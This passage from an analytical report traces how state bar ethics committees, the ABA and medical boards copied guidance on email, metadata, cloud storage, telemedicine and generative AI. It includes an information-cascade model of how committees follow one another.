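Florida's committee took up cloud storage next. It endorsed New York's recommendations and found a 2011 Iowa opinion especially helpful in practice, according to Ambrogi's *Florida Legal Ethics Opinion Clears Way for Cloud Computing* (2013). Iowa's committee had worried about lawyers losing their own files. Slides on the Iowa Legislature's website illustrate the point with outages at Amazon and Google, and suggest asking whether the lawyer has a second copy elsewhere. The Florida Bar approved the resulting Opinion 12-3 on July 26, 2013, according to Smith Hulsey's *Attorney Technology Forecast*. Ten years later, the committee writing Florida's AI opinion condensed Opinion 12-3 into three bullet points.

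| Check on the vendor | New Jersey, 2006 | New York, 2010 | Florida, 2013 (cloud) | Florida, 2024 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable duty of confidentiality | Required | Suggested | Recommended | Recommended |
| Notice to the lawyer of legal demands for client data | No | Suggested | Recommended | Recommended, along with notice of breaches |
| Adequate security measures and policies | No | Suggested | Recommended | Recommended |
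| Available technology to keep intruders out | Required | Suggested | Recommended | No |
| Ability to delete copies and move the data | No | Suggested | Only whether the vendor keeps the data | Only whether the vendor keeps the data |
| Reputation, limits on liability, ownership claims | No | No | Recommended | Recommended |
| Lawyer's unrestricted access to the files | No | No | Recommended | No |

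The advice became firmer as it passed from one committee to another. New York's committee listed things a lawyer might consider, and Florida's told lawyers they "should" do them. Some of the advice was also dropped. Omitting access makes sense, because a lawyer who loses access to a chatbot does not usually lose the client's file. It is less clear why the AI opinion omits technical safeguards, which were half of New Jersey's test, though the committee did cite the general duty to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized access.

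The summaries also left things out. Hinshaw's *Florida Bar Issues Proposed Advisory Opinion Regarding Cloud Computing* describes New York's committee as recommending three steps, but the committee listed four, including one about deleting copies and moving the data that the summary omits.

Florida's AI opinion cites three cloud opinions in support of its vendor checks, from Florida, New York and Iowa. The support is narrower than these citations suggest, because Florida's cloud opinion took the duty of confidentiality from New York's, which took it from New Jersey, a state the AI opinion never mentions.

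The same thing happened on a larger scale in New Hampshire and Alaska. The New Hampshire Bar Association's *Ethics Committee Advisory Opinion #2012-13/04* (2013) "adopts the consensus among states" that lawyers may use the cloud with reasonable care. A year later, the Alaska Bar Association's *Cloud Computing & the Practice of Law* (2014) drew heavily on New Hampshire's opinion, concurred with the consensus and listed 16 more opinions in a footnote. One dates from 1999, and New Jersey's 2006 opinion is numbered 107, apparently a slip for 701. A later committee could easily have counted all 17 as separate judgments about the cloud, although several came from committees that had read each other's opinions and at least one was about scanned documents.

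### What Mississippi took from the ABA

The ABA's committee soon cited Florida's AI opinion in its Opinion 512, along with the joint opinion from Pennsylvania and Philadelphia. It also seems to have borrowed some of Florida's wording. Florida's committee had barred lawyers from delegating to AI any function that requires "a lawyer's personal judgment and participation". The ABA's version refers to "judgment or participation", which is slightly broader. Three and a half months later, Mississippi's committee used the ABA's version.

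Florida's text also reached Mississippi through the questions put to the Mississippi Bar's committee. One was whether a lawyer must verify "the accuracy and sufficiency of all work performed by generative AI". The wording is from Florida's opinion, with "work" in place of "research". Another question, on billing practices that duplicate charges or inflate hours, also follows Florida closely. Whoever asked them had probably read Florida's opinion or something derived from it.

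The committee dropped "all" from its heading and answered the verification question mainly with a passage of about 150 words from the ABA's Opinion 512.

Some commentary has exaggerated this borrowing. The long passage is the only one the committee expressly adopted, and it makes up less than a tenth of the opinion. The National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026), which criticizes the passage, correctly reports that a sentence in it comes verbatim from the ABA. LawSnap's *Mississippi and ABA AI Ethics Opinions Criticized for Inadequate Verification Guidance*, which appears to summarize that article, incorrectly describes the whole opinion as "adopted verbatim".

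Mississippi's committee did borrow shorter pieces, some without quotation marks. Its sentence on flat fees is close to the ABA's, but the committee added contingency fees and removed the ABA's condition that AI make the work "much" faster. Its definition of generative AI, as software that produces "a statistically probable output when prompted", matches the ABA's. Florida's committee had quoted nearly the same words from a page on IBM's website, so Mississippi's definition probably originated with IBM.

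Mississippi's committee also reasoned for itself. It told lawyers to treat AI as a "virtual assistant" and to "trust but verify". It justified partial checking by pointing out that a tool is useless if lawyers must redo everything it does. Most of its advice on confidentiality is in its own words.

### Measuring how much text is shared

Political scientists have measured this kind of copying in state legislation, where there is enough text for software to compare. Linder, Desmarais, Burgess and colleagues (*Text as Policy*, 2020) applied a method from genetics to about 500,000 state bills. The software lines up two texts, adds points for matching words, subtracts points for words that differ or are missing, and finds the stretch with the highest score. It can therefore detect copying even if someone has changed a few words, as the ABA did with "and" and "or".

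The researchers checked the scores against existing evidence. Bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures had classed as covering the same policy shared a lot of text, and so did bills from sponsors with similar politics. States also shared more text with each other if earlier research had found that policies spread between them.

Journalists at USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity (2019) looked for copies of model bills, many written by industry groups and advocates. They found more than 10,000 bills introduced over eight years that were copied almost entirely from models, and more than 2,100 of them became law.

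Both projects cover bills, and the method would need changes to work on ethics opinions. Committees quote the same conduct rules at length, so two opinions could score high even if neither committee had seen the other's. A fair comparison would have to remove the rules first and treat open quotation differently from silent copying. That distinction matters less for bills, which rarely cite their sources.

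### Why committees borrow

Committees have practical reasons to borrow one another's text. Their members have limited time, and few know much about how AI works. Their states have similar rules, so another committee's answer usually fits. Artigliere, in *Florida’s New Advisory Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Hits the Mark*, recommended Florida's opinion to other bars because it applies "existing universal ethical rules" to AI.

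Political scientists call the wider pattern policy diffusion, in which one jurisdiction's adoption of a policy affects later adoption by others. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) studied antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000 and distinguished four causes. A city may learn from whether a policy worked elsewhere, imitate a larger city without asking whether the policy worked, compete with its neighbors for business, or act because a higher government coerces it. They found evidence of all four. The effect of imitation faded quickly, and larger cities were better at learning from others.

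Learning in this sense hardly fits the AI opinions. The ABA issued its opinion only six months after Florida's final opinion, too soon for anyone to know whether Florida's advice had prevented any mistakes. Committees could usefully learn from each other's arguments, but they had no results to go on.

Competition does not fit well either. A lawyer is unlikely to move to another state for a more lenient AI opinion, though an insurance company might well care which states regulate it lightly. The ABA also cannot coerce anyone. A state's supreme court can give orders to its own bar, as California's did when it told the State Bar to consider new comments, but that does not explain why Mississippi's committee followed the ABA's.

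That leaves imitation and the related pressure of professional norms. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) gave both as reasons, besides coercion, that organizations in the same field grow so alike. Uncertainty leads organizations to copy those that seem successful, and professional training and networks teach people the same idea of proper conduct.

Both explanations fit ethics committees. AI was new and poorly understood in 2024, and lawyers who specialize in professional responsibility are a small group who attend the same conferences and work from the same ABA rules. Alaska's committee seemed to value agreeing with other states when it wrote that its state "joins the community of bar associations" permitting cloud storage. But copied wording doesn't prove that a committee adopted an answer without thinking about it. Members may have studied the question, agreed with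 the earlier answer and seen no reason to rewrite it.

### When following others hides what each committee knows

Borrowing can be reasonable for each committee and still make the whole group more likely to be wrong. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can happen through an information cascade, in which later deciders follow earlier ones and disregard their own evidence.

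Suppose committees take turns answering a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, such as whether lawyers can rely on AI summaries of contracts after testing the tool on a sample. Each committee studies the question privately and reaches the correct view 70% of the time. It can also see how earlier committees answered, but not why.

Committee A has nobody to follow, so it answers as its own study suggests. If Committee B's study agrees with A's answer, B gives the same answer. If not, B has one piece of evidence on each side and flips a coin.

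Now suppose A and B both answered yes, and Committee C's own study points to no. A's answer and C's study cancel out, but B's answer is still some evidence for yes, because B was more likely to answer yes if yes was correct. C can calculate that yes has about a 57% chance of being right, so it should answer yes despite its own study. Committee D therefore learns nothing new from C's answer. It faces the same choice as C and also answers yes, as does every committee after it.

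The chance that this starts with a wrong answer is easy to work out. A is wrong 30% of the time. When A is wrong, B joins it 65% of the time: 30% because B's own study is also wrong, and 35% because B's study is right but the coin favors A. Multiplying gives

0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195.

The same calculation for a correct start gives 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595. In the remaining 21% of cases A and B disagree, their answers cancel, and C and D begin again as if they were the first. Leaving out those restarts, the chance that the sequence eventually settles on the wrong answer is

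0.195 ÷ (0.195 + 0.595) = 0.195 ÷ 0.79, or about 25%.

It also settles quickly. There is only about a 4% chance that the question is still open after four committees.

If one committee working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, the majority of 25 such committees would be wrong only about 2% of the time, provided each studied the question and voted without seeing the others' answers. In a cascade, where committees follow earlier opinions, 25 matching opinions are little more reliable than one committee's.

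A respected national body can raise or lower the error rate. If the ABA's committee answers first and the states believe it is right 71% of the time, slightly more often than their own committees, every state should follow it at once. The whole country is then wrong 29% of the time, compared with 25% in an ordinary cascade, where equally good committees take turns. If the ABA's committee is right 85% of the time, the error rate falls to 15%. The national body improves on the ordinary cascade only if it is right more than about 75% of the time.

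### Where the cascade model fits badly

The model assumes that committees see only earlier committees' answers, but real committees also publish their reasons. A later committee can therefore see that Mississippi's endorsement of the ABA's position on sampling adds one argument and no new test of any tool, and can give it less weight. Virginia's bar knew the ABA's view on flat fees and rejected its emphasis on time, whereas a committee in a cascade would have followed the ABA. The model is less suited to the fee question anyway, because how much of the savings lawyers should keep is partly a matter of fairness and may have no correct answer.

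However, a committee that repeats another's argument without checking its facts adds no more evidence than one that copies its conclusion. According to the National Law Review, the ABA's committee cited a Stanford study in which leading legal research tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The main text of Mississippi's opinion includes the ABA's conclusion that tools built for lawyers may need less checking, but leaves out those error rates.

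Unlike the model's committees, which each decide once, real committees can also change their minds. Even in the model, cascades break easily because they rest on little evidence. After A and B have answered yes, one public test that points to no and is as reliable as a committee's own study would be enough for later committees to start relying on their own studies again. Published error rates are therefore more useful than another matching opinion.

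The 2% figure is too favorable to independent committees because it is correct only if their mistakes are unrelated. The committees read the same rules, the same news about fake citations and the same vendors' descriptions of the products. If a vendor misled all of them about what its tool stores, 25 separate studies would repeat the error. Copying therefore probably does less harm than the gap between 25% and 2% suggests, though nobody can estimate the harm without knowing how much of their information the committees share.

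## Earlier guidance for lawyers on email, metadata and cloud storage

Before generative AI, bar committees advised lawyers on email, cloud storage, and metadata, the hidden data in document files. The states reached much the same answer on email and cloud storage, but they still disagree about what a lawyer may do with the metadata in an opponent's document.

### Email

The first opinions on email were strict. In January 1995 South Carolina's ethics committee advised that a lawyer who communicated with clients over electronic media might violate the confidentiality rule. The lawyer needed either "certainty" that the messages would stay confidential or an express waiver from the client, according to the South Carolina Bar's *Ethics Advisory Opinion 97-08*.

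The Iowa Supreme Court's ethics board took a similar position in August 1996. Critics had asked it to drop an earlier demand for encryption, arguing that the internet was no riskier than a telephone call or a courier. The board called the comparison beside the point and replied that "the question is whether it is risky, and how risky". For sensitive material it required either the client's written consent or encryption, passwords or similar protection. Hricik and Falkingham (2005), in *Lawyers Still Worry Too Much About Transmitting E-Mail Over the Internet*, examined the two facts the board had relied on. The first was that the operators of routers, the computers that pass messages along, could read unencrypted mail, but phone companies could listen to calls just as easily. The second was that Visa and Mastercard could not verify who was sending a card number online, which has nothing to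 do with eavesdropping.

Several later committees departed from the matching early opinions of South Carolina and Iowa, although in the previous chapter's model of an information cascade, two matching answers at the start are enough to make every later committee follow. In May 1997 the Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* discussed the South Carolina and Iowa opinions and rejected their conclusion. It looked at how email travels and found that intercepting a message in transit over phone lines would take an illegal wiretap. Arizona's committee had allowed unencrypted email a month earlier, and Vermont's and North Dakota's did so the same year.

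South Carolina's committee reversed itself in June 1997, after the bar's technology committee asked it to reconsider. It said that email had become commonplace and that better technology and changes in the law now justified an expectation of privacy. But the law had changed less than the committee implied, because Congress had passed the federal statute it relied on in 1986 and amended it in 1994, before the strict opinion.

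The D.C. Bar's *Ethics Opinion 281*, issued in February 1998, argued that the strict opinions had overlooked some facts. Any communication can be intercepted, including a conversation in a bugged conference room, and the rule requires only a reasonable effort to keep confidences. Email crosses the internet in separate packets, which an eavesdropper would struggle to collect and reassemble, and intercepting it was already a crime.

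| Date | Body | Unencrypted email to clients |
|---|---|---|
| January 1995 | South Carolina | Express waiver needed unless confidentiality is certain |
| August 1996 | Iowa | Written consent or technical protection needed for sensitive material |
| May 1997 | Illinois | Allowed except for extraordinarily sensitive matters |
| June 1997 | South Carolina | Allowed; lawyer should discuss options such as encryption |
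| September 1997 | Pennsylvania | Allowed only with the client's consent |
| February 1998 | District of Columbia | Allowed unless the circumstances call for more security |
| November 1998 | Tennessee | Allowed only with the client's consent |
| March 1999 | ABA | Allowed; lawyer should consult the client about highly sensitive information |
| May 2017 | ABA | Depends on several factors; lawyer should consider encryption for sensitive messages |

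The strict view therefore lasted 29 months in South Carolina, and it faded more slowly elsewhere. In 1997 Iowa's board stopped requiring written permission but still wanted clients to acknowledge the risk in writing. Hricik and Falkingham wrote in 2005 that no bar association prohibited unencrypted email any longer, but lawyers still needed consent in Pennsylvania and Tennessee, which are both on their list of 17 jurisdictions.

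Classifying the opinions as strict or permissive also takes some judgment. The D.C. committee cited a 1995 North Carolina opinion as an example of the restrictive view, while Hricik and Falkingham read it as allowing unencrypted email. Either reading is defensible, because the opinion told lawyers to take reasonable care and to warn the client if a method was prone to interception.

When the ABA's committee issued Formal Opinion 99-413 on March 10, 1999, at least nine jurisdictions already allowed lawyers to use unencrypted email without routinely getting client consent. One was Minnesota, whose lawyers board had called this the "prevalent view" in January. The ABA's committee agreed that email offers a reasonable expectation of privacy, both technically and legally, and is as secure as ordinary mail, landlines and faxes.

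These opinions were not fully independent of one another. The ABA's committee and those in Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio had cited Hricik's articles from the late 1990s, and all the permissive opinions relied partly on the premise that intercepting email is illegal. In 2004 two judges of a federal appeals court in Boston ruled, in *United States v. Councilman*, that the wiretap law did not cover email held briefly in a computer on its way to the recipient. That ruling cast doubt on the premise until the full court reversed it in 2005.

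The ABA's committee restated the 1999 opinion in *Formal Opinion 11-459* (2011) and replaced it in May 2017 with Formal Opinion 477, which it revised the same month as 477R. As of 2005, the danger that worried Iowa's board had not materialized. Hricik and Falkingham found no reported case of anyone intercepting email by tapping a router, and the major insurers told them they had received no claims. By 2017 lawyers were reading their email on phones and tablets and storing it in the cloud, and the committee saw each device and storage location as a new place where information could leak, according to the ABA Journal's *Using unencrypted email in client communications not always enough, ethics opinion indicates*.

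The new opinion still accepts unencrypted email for routine messages but no longer treats email as private by default. According to Spahn's summary, a lawyer must weigh a set of factors to decide what efforts are reasonable, and should consider encrypting sensitive messages. Texas's committee had taken a similar position in 2015, when it approved email but described about half a dozen situations that might call for more security, such as using a borrowed computer or writing to an account that other people can open.

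### Metadata

Besides the text on the screen, a word processing file contains metadata, which may include the author's name, the dates of changes, comments, earlier drafts and deleted passages. According to the ABA Journal's *Metadata Minefield*, metadata revealed that the drug company Merck had altered data about its painkiller Vioxx.

Committees have had to answer two questions about metadata. The first is whether a lawyer who sends a file must take reasonable care to keep confidences out of its metadata, and they all agree that the lawyer must. The Mississippi Bar's *Ethics Opinion No. 259* (2012) counted 16 states and the District of Columbia that had said yes and none that had said no. Lawyers can easily take this precaution by running software that removes the metadata or by sending a PDF.

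State bars disagree about whether a lawyer who receives a file may search it for metadata. Suppose a New York lawyer emails a draft settlement to a lawyer in Denver, who searches the file and finds a deleted comment stating the most the New York lawyer's client will pay. Under the Colorado Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 119* (2008), the Denver lawyer was generally free to search, unless the sender had already warned that the metadata contained confidential information, but would probably have to tell the New York lawyer about the comment. If the Denver lawyer had sent the draft instead, the New York lawyer could not have searched it for metadata at all.

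New York's state bar committee banned lawyers from reviewing metadata in 2001, in Opinion 749. It reasoned that using technology "to surreptitiously obtain information" that may be privileged violates the spirit of the rules against dishonesty and against conduct that harms the administration of justice. On August 5, 2006, the ABA's committee took the opposite view in Formal Opinion 06-442, finding nothing in the Model Rules that specifically forbids a lawyer to review and use metadata. The closest provision, Rule 4.4(b), only requires a lawyer who receives a document sent by mistake to notify the sender.

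Other committees could then follow either New York or the ABA. Florida's sided with New York the same year. In Opinion 2007-02, the Alabama State Bar (2007) quoted the New York committee's reasoning and agreed with it. Arizona's committee objected that the ABA's approach left the sender "at the mercy of the recipient lawyer" and might drive careful lawyers to stop sending electronic documents. The North Carolina State Bar also followed New York. It listed Alabama, Arizona, Florida and Maine as having done so, and Colorado, Maryland and Pennsylvania as agreeing with the ABA.

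The table combines lists from the North Carolina and Mississippi committees with one in JD Supra's *Lawyers Beware*, which extends the count to the end of 2016. The years come from the opinions' dates or numbers.

| May the recipient search for metadata? | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| No | New York (2001), Florida (2006), Alabama (2007), Arizona (2007), Maine (2008), New Hampshire (2009), North Carolina (2009), West Virginia (2009), Mississippi (2012) |
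| Yes, unless the lawyer knows it was included by mistake | District of Columbia (2007) |
| Generally yes, often with conditions | ABA (2006), Maryland (2006), Colorado (2008), Pennsylvania (2009), Vermont (2009), Oregon (2011), Washington (2012), Wisconsin (2012), New Jersey (2016) |
| No specific rule | Texas (2016) |

That makes nine states against eight, with the District of Columbia and Texas in neither group. The D.C. Bar's *Ethics Opinion 341* lets a lawyer review metadata unless the lawyer actually knows that the sender included it by mistake, although *Lawyers Beware* lists the District with the states that ban searching.

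The conditions also make the groups less distinct. In Washington, a lawyer may look at readily accessible metadata but may not use special software to recover the rest. Mississippi's committee banned "mining", which it compared to searching an opponent's briefcase during a break in a deposition. But it defined mining as using software other than the program that created the document or the computer's operating system, and it accepted the use of "track changes" when lawyers are drafting together. A Mississippi lawyer who found the deleted comment by clicking a button in Word could argue that this was not mining. But the committee also described mining more broadly, as searching for what the sender did not mean to show, and that description would cover this.

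Differences between the states' rules explain part of the split. Maryland had not adopted Rule 4.4(b) when its committee considered the question, and the Maryland State Bar Association wrote that this "heavily influenced" its permissive answer. The District of Columbia's version of the rule is stricter than the ABA's. It forbids lawyers to examine a document they already know was sent by mistake, and the D.C. committee saw no reason to exempt hidden parts of a document.

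Perlman (2010), in *The Legal Ethics of Metadata Mining*, proposed that all states make this connection. A state that lets lawyers read privileged documents sent to them by mistake would also let them read metadata, and a state that forbids reading such documents would also forbid reading metadata when the recipient has reason to think it is protected. Each state's rules on the two would then be consistent, though the states would still differ.

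North Carolina's Rule 4.4(b), like the ABA's, requires only notice to the sender. The state's committee went further by relying on the ban on conduct "prejudicial to the administration of justice", and it forbade lawyers even to use metadata they had come across by accident. The ABA's committee reached the opposite answer from nearly the same text.

Nobody has settled lawyers' duties on metadata nationally. Library Boy's *Lawyers' Ethical Responsibilities Relating to Metadata* (2010) quotes the phrase "no clear consensus" from an ABA chart. The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, still saw a "wide disparity" among state bars in 2013. A working group of the New Jersey Supreme Court reviewed other states' opinions in 2015 and reported "no clear majority view", according to CloudNine, which sells software for handling electronic evidence.

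The ABA amended its official comments in 2012 to mention metadata. Under the version in the Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.4*, a lawyer who receives metadata must notify the sender only if the lawyer knows or reasonably should know that it was sent by mistake. That wording leaves open whether the lawyer may search for metadata.

New Jersey settled the handling of metadata through binding rules. Its working group recommended letting lawyers review metadata they had not asked for if they reasonably believe the sender did not include it by mistake. In its *Administrative Determinations* (2016), the New Jersey Supreme Court amended Rule 4.4(b) and other rules, according to Gibbons Law Alert's *The Metadata Minefield*. The Texas Professional Ethics Committee's *Opinion 665* found no specific rule on what a recipient of metadata must do and did not try to supply one.

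### Cloud storage

Cloud storage raised the older question of whether a lawyer may entrust client files to an outside company. New Jersey's opinion on scanned files, discussed in the previous chapter, and a Nevada opinion both date from 2006. North Carolina's committee approved web-based document systems in 2008, provided that each client could see only its own file and that any outside company running the system protected the data.

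In December 2009 Arizona's committee approved a similar system for storing and retrieving files online. When the North Carolina State Bar addressed cloud software more broadly in 2011 Formal Ethics Opinion 6, it cited Arizona's opinion as support, describing it as concurring with North Carolina's own 2008 opinion. The State Bar also drew on its 1995 email opinion, in which the committee had written that lawyers need not use "only infallibly secure methods of communication". The same sentence appears in its metadata opinion.

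The committee declined to list mandatory security measures because it thought a list would create a "false sense of security" while the risks kept changing. It instead recommended precautions, including a confidentiality agreement with the vendor, a way to get the data back if the vendor closes, and a review of the vendor's encryption and backups.

Seven more states had issued opinions by the end of 2011, and another eight followed in 2012 and 2013. Ambrogi (2014), in *Cloud Ethics Opinions*, counted 19 states in May 2014, all of which allowed lawyers to use the cloud if they took reasonable steps to protect client information. A speaker at an ABA technology conference had counted 18, according to the ABA Journal's *Ethics rulings tell lawyers to seek security when in the cloud*. Counting was difficult partly because people treated the ABA's list as complete when it was missing at least Connecticut,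 Florida and Virginia.

The usual figure today is 30 states, which comes from Clio's *A List of All the Ethics Opinions on Cloud Computing for Lawyers*. Clio sells cloud software to law firms and has an interest in a high number. Its list does name 30 states, including all 19 of Ambrogi's, but some of the opinions are only loosely about cloud computing. North Dakota's dates from 1999 and concerns online backups. Louisiana's is mainly about competence with technology. Michigan has two opinions, one also mainly about competence and the other approving the cloud only in passing. Leaving out those three states and New Jersey, whose committee was considering scanned files, gives 26. None of the 30 states bans cloud storage.

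All of these states use some form of the "reasonable care" standard, but they disagree on what it requires. Massachusetts tells lawyers to get the client's approval before storing particularly sensitive information online. Vermont suggests considering whether some documents, such as wills, should stay on paper. Pennsylvania's committee published 15 possible safeguards, while Kentucky's took no position on particular practices because "technology evolves every day", according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers have an ethical duty to safeguard confidential information in the cloud*. Lucian Pera, a legal ethics specialist, said lawyers ask him which cloud companies they may use, but he thought an ethics opinion answering that question would start going out of date the day it appeared.

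The states reached this agreement with little help from the ABA. The only ABA opinion on Clio's list, from 1995, concerns outside companies with access to a firm's database. In 2012 the ABA did add a similar test to its Model Rules. The official comments list factors for judging whether a lawyer's precautions were reasonable, including how sensitive the information is, how likely it is to get out without further safeguards, and what those safeguards would cost.

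### The 2012 comment on technology

In August 2012 the ABA's House of Delegates also amended Comment 8 to Model Rule 1.1, which covers how lawyers stay competent. Lawyers were already expected to keep up with changes in the law and its practice, and the delegates added the words "including the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology".

Delaware adopted the change first, in January 2013. LawNext's *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence* lists 21 states by the end of 2015, at least 37 by the end of 2019, and now 40 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. A few of these adoptions are unusual. Montana put the language in the preamble to its rules, and in New York the state bar association, not the courts, adopted the comment.

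Most states, but not all, took the ABA's wording. North Carolina limits the duty to technology "relevant to the lawyer's practice". The District of Columbia approved its own version in April 2025, after a bar committee concluded that adding "procedures, and technology" to an existing comment would be enough (Ambrogi, *D.C. Adopts Duty of Technology Competence for Lawyers*, 2025). Colorado adopted a longer version in 2016, which also covered "changes in communications". In January 2026, the state's supreme court replaced it with nearly the ABA's text and added a comment on AI in the same order (Colorado Supreme Court, *Rule Change 2026(02)*, 2026). Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) describes Colorado as the first jurisdiction with AI-specific amendments to its lawyer ethics rules.

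New Jersey is the only state known to have rejected the comment. In 2025, its supreme court considered two proposals from its committee on AI. It approved a requirement that lawyers take a course credit in technology but declined to add the comment, according to a notice from the New Jersey Courts (2025). The court gave no reasons, as LawNext's *N.J. Supreme Court Adopts Tech CLE Requirement* (2025) noted. The decision probably makes little difference to lawyers there, who still have a binding duty to be competent.

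The comment spread more slowly than the opinions on email because a court had to approve it in most states, but it produced more uniform wording than any of the advisory opinions. It has spread widely partly because it requires little. It does not specify which technologies are relevant or how well a lawyer must understand them.

### Why metadata stayed divisive

The same committees considered both the lawyer who sends a file containing metadata and the lawyer who receives it, often in a single opinion. They agreed unanimously about the sender but split over the receiver. Neither the newness of the technology nor the committees' habit of borrowing from one another can explain that difference, because both applied equally to the two questions.

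The sender's duty to protect metadata comes from the confidentiality rule, which is much the same in every state and also underlies the advice on email and cloud storage. Meeting that duty protects the lawyer's own client and harms no one. Reading the metadata, however, would help the recipient's client and hurt the opponent's, and the rules on documents sent by mistake vary from state to state. Better information about packets and wiretaps could show that Iowa's board was mistaken about email, but technical facts about Microsoft Word can't settle whether reading an opponent's deleted comment is diligence or snooping.

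Lawyers also had more reason to press for an answer on email than on metadata. By 1997 email was part of ordinary practice, and a strict rule interfered with their work every day. A ban on searching metadata has almost no effect on a lawyer's daily work, and anyone worried about states that permit searching can send a PDF.

The ABA played a smaller part than its standing would suggest. It confirmed what at least nine jurisdictions had already decided about email, and the states mostly agreed on cloud storage without it. Its metadata opinion came five years after New York's, and several states considered the ABA's position and rejected it.

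Committees also found it easier to agree on email and cloud storage because "reasonable care" leaves so much open. Committees in Massachusetts and Kentucky can use the same phrase and give a lawyer different advice about the same file. Whether a lawyer may search an opponent's document for metadata needs something closer to a yes-or-no answer. Among the questions that now divide the AI opinions, the dispute over flat fees is the most similar to the metadata question, and both depend partly on fairness.

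## Medical boards, from telemedicine to AI

Medical boards, like state bars, argued over an earlier technology before generative AI arrived. For medical boards it was telemedicine, in which a doctor treats a patient by video, phone or computer. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) responded with a voluntary model policy. The Texas Medical Board adopted a binding rule, but a federal judge blocked it.

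### The telemedicine policy

The main question was whether a doctor could treat a patient without having met them in person. In April 2014 the FSMB's delegates adopted the *Model Policy for the Appropriate Use of Telemedicine Technologies in the Practice of Medicine*, which replaced a 2002 guideline on using the internet. The new policy let a doctor take on a new patient remotely if the care met the standard that would apply in an office. The doctor needed a license in the patient's state and could not prescribe based only on an online questionnaire. The policy's definition of telemedicine generally left out ordinary phone calls, although some telemedicine companies relied on them.

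The FSMB wrote the policy for boards to copy, with a blank for each board's name. Virginia's medical board issued a guidance document in 2015 that follows the policy's structure and much of its wording. A national count of adoptions would be hard to interpret, because a board could take the whole text, borrow a paragraph or put the same idea into a regulation. Some legislatures also settled the question themselves.

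The delegates voted to replace the model in 2022, after the pandemic had made remote care common. The new version leaves more room for phone calls. It also describes when a doctor might treat someone in another state without a full license there, such as follow-up care for an existing patient who is traveling. Each board still had to decide whether to update its own policy.

### The Texas rule

Teladoc, which began in Dallas, connected patients by phone with doctors they had never met. In June 2011 the Texas Medical Board told the company in a letter that its doctors could not prescribe without first examining a patient in person. The board's rule at the time was less definite, requiring doctors to reach a diagnosis through acceptable practices "such as" taking a history and doing a physical examination.

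Teladoc sued in state court. On December 31, 2014, an appeals court in Austin held that the letter was in substance a new rule, which the board had adopted without the public notice and comment that Texas law requires. Minnesota's lawyers board had lost the 2001 case over its Opinion 13 for a similar reason.

The Texas board then went through the formal process and, in April 2015, adopted a rule that required an in-person examination before a doctor could prescribe for a new patient, with an exception for some video visits in which the patient was at a medical site. Teladoc sued again, this time in federal court under antitrust law. It argued that the board, where doctors held 12 of the 19 seats, was shutting out their cheaper competitors. Two months earlier, in a case about North Carolina's dental board, the US Supreme Court had ruled that a board controlled by members of the profession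 it regulates is immune from antitrust suits only if the state actively supervises it.

Judge Robert Pitman blocked the rule on May 29, 2015, a few days before it would have taken effect, and later refused to dismiss the case. The board appealed, then dropped its appeal in 2016. In 2017 the Texas legislature passed S.B. 1107, which lets doctors take on patients remotely and forbids state agencies to hold telemedicine to a higher standard of care than in-person visits. Teladoc ended its lawsuit that year.

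The FSMB and the Texas board had answered the same question in opposite ways within a year. The federation's voluntary policy could not stop a member board from adopting a different rule, but it gave nobody much to sue over, and it lasted eight years. Doctors could have lost their licenses under the Texas rule, so a company with money at stake had a strong reason to fight it. The dispute also shows that a board can't avoid a legal challenge by putting a new requirement in a letter and calling it an interpretation.

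### The FSMB's AI policy

The FSMB started work on AI well before ChatGPT, with a symposium in November 2019. It then set up a task force, which concluded that boards should think of AI as a tool and begin with the duties of doctors who choose to use it. FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) follows that advice. Nine members of state boards and two outside experts drafted it, and the delegates adopted it in Nashville in April 2024. In its press release, FSMB (2024) called it some of the first guidance to set out clear steps for doctors.

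The committee argued that rules for particular uses of AI would soon be out of date, so it relied on four established principles of medical ethics: respect for patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. It used these principles to derive seven headings for its recommendations: transparency and disclosure, education, responsible use and accountability, equity and access, privacy and data security, oversight, and continual review.

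The most important sentence makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. If a tool recommends a blood thinner, a doctor who prescribes it should be able to give a medical reason, because just following the recommendation may fall below the standard of care even if the patient recovers. A doctor who decides against the drug should write down why. The policy also doesn't allow doctors to run the tool and then ignore the result. If nobody can explain how the tool works, the doctor should still offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its answer. That is a lot to ask, since the committee itself described some of these algorithms as too complex for humans to understand.

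The FSMB committee's advice on consent is broader than most of the advice to lawyers. The ABA's committee tied consent mainly to "self-learning" tools, while the FSMB's committee wrote that doctors should get a patient's consent before using any AI tool in the patient's care. It counted voice recognition as a form of AI, so read literally, its advice is that doctors should ask permission before dictating a note with voice recognition.

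The policy mainly urges boards to show restraint. It reminds them that they regulate doctors, not technology, and warns them against "regulatory overreach". It recommends more scrutiny as a tool's work comes closer to practicing medicine. It also recommends that boards write clear guidelines on when doctors must tell patients about AI, and keep their authority to discipline doctors who misuse it.

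Doctors' groups objected to the division of responsibility. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association (AMA), complained that the policy would make doctors "solely liable" and argued for shared liability, according to *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (Payne, 2024). "Solely" overstates the policy, which also gives duties to developers, hospitals and insurers. But a medical board has no power over a software company, so the doctor may well be the only one held responsible for a mistake in a board's proceedings. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, thought hospitals that buy or install AI badly should bear some of the liability.

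### How the policy changed in New Mexico

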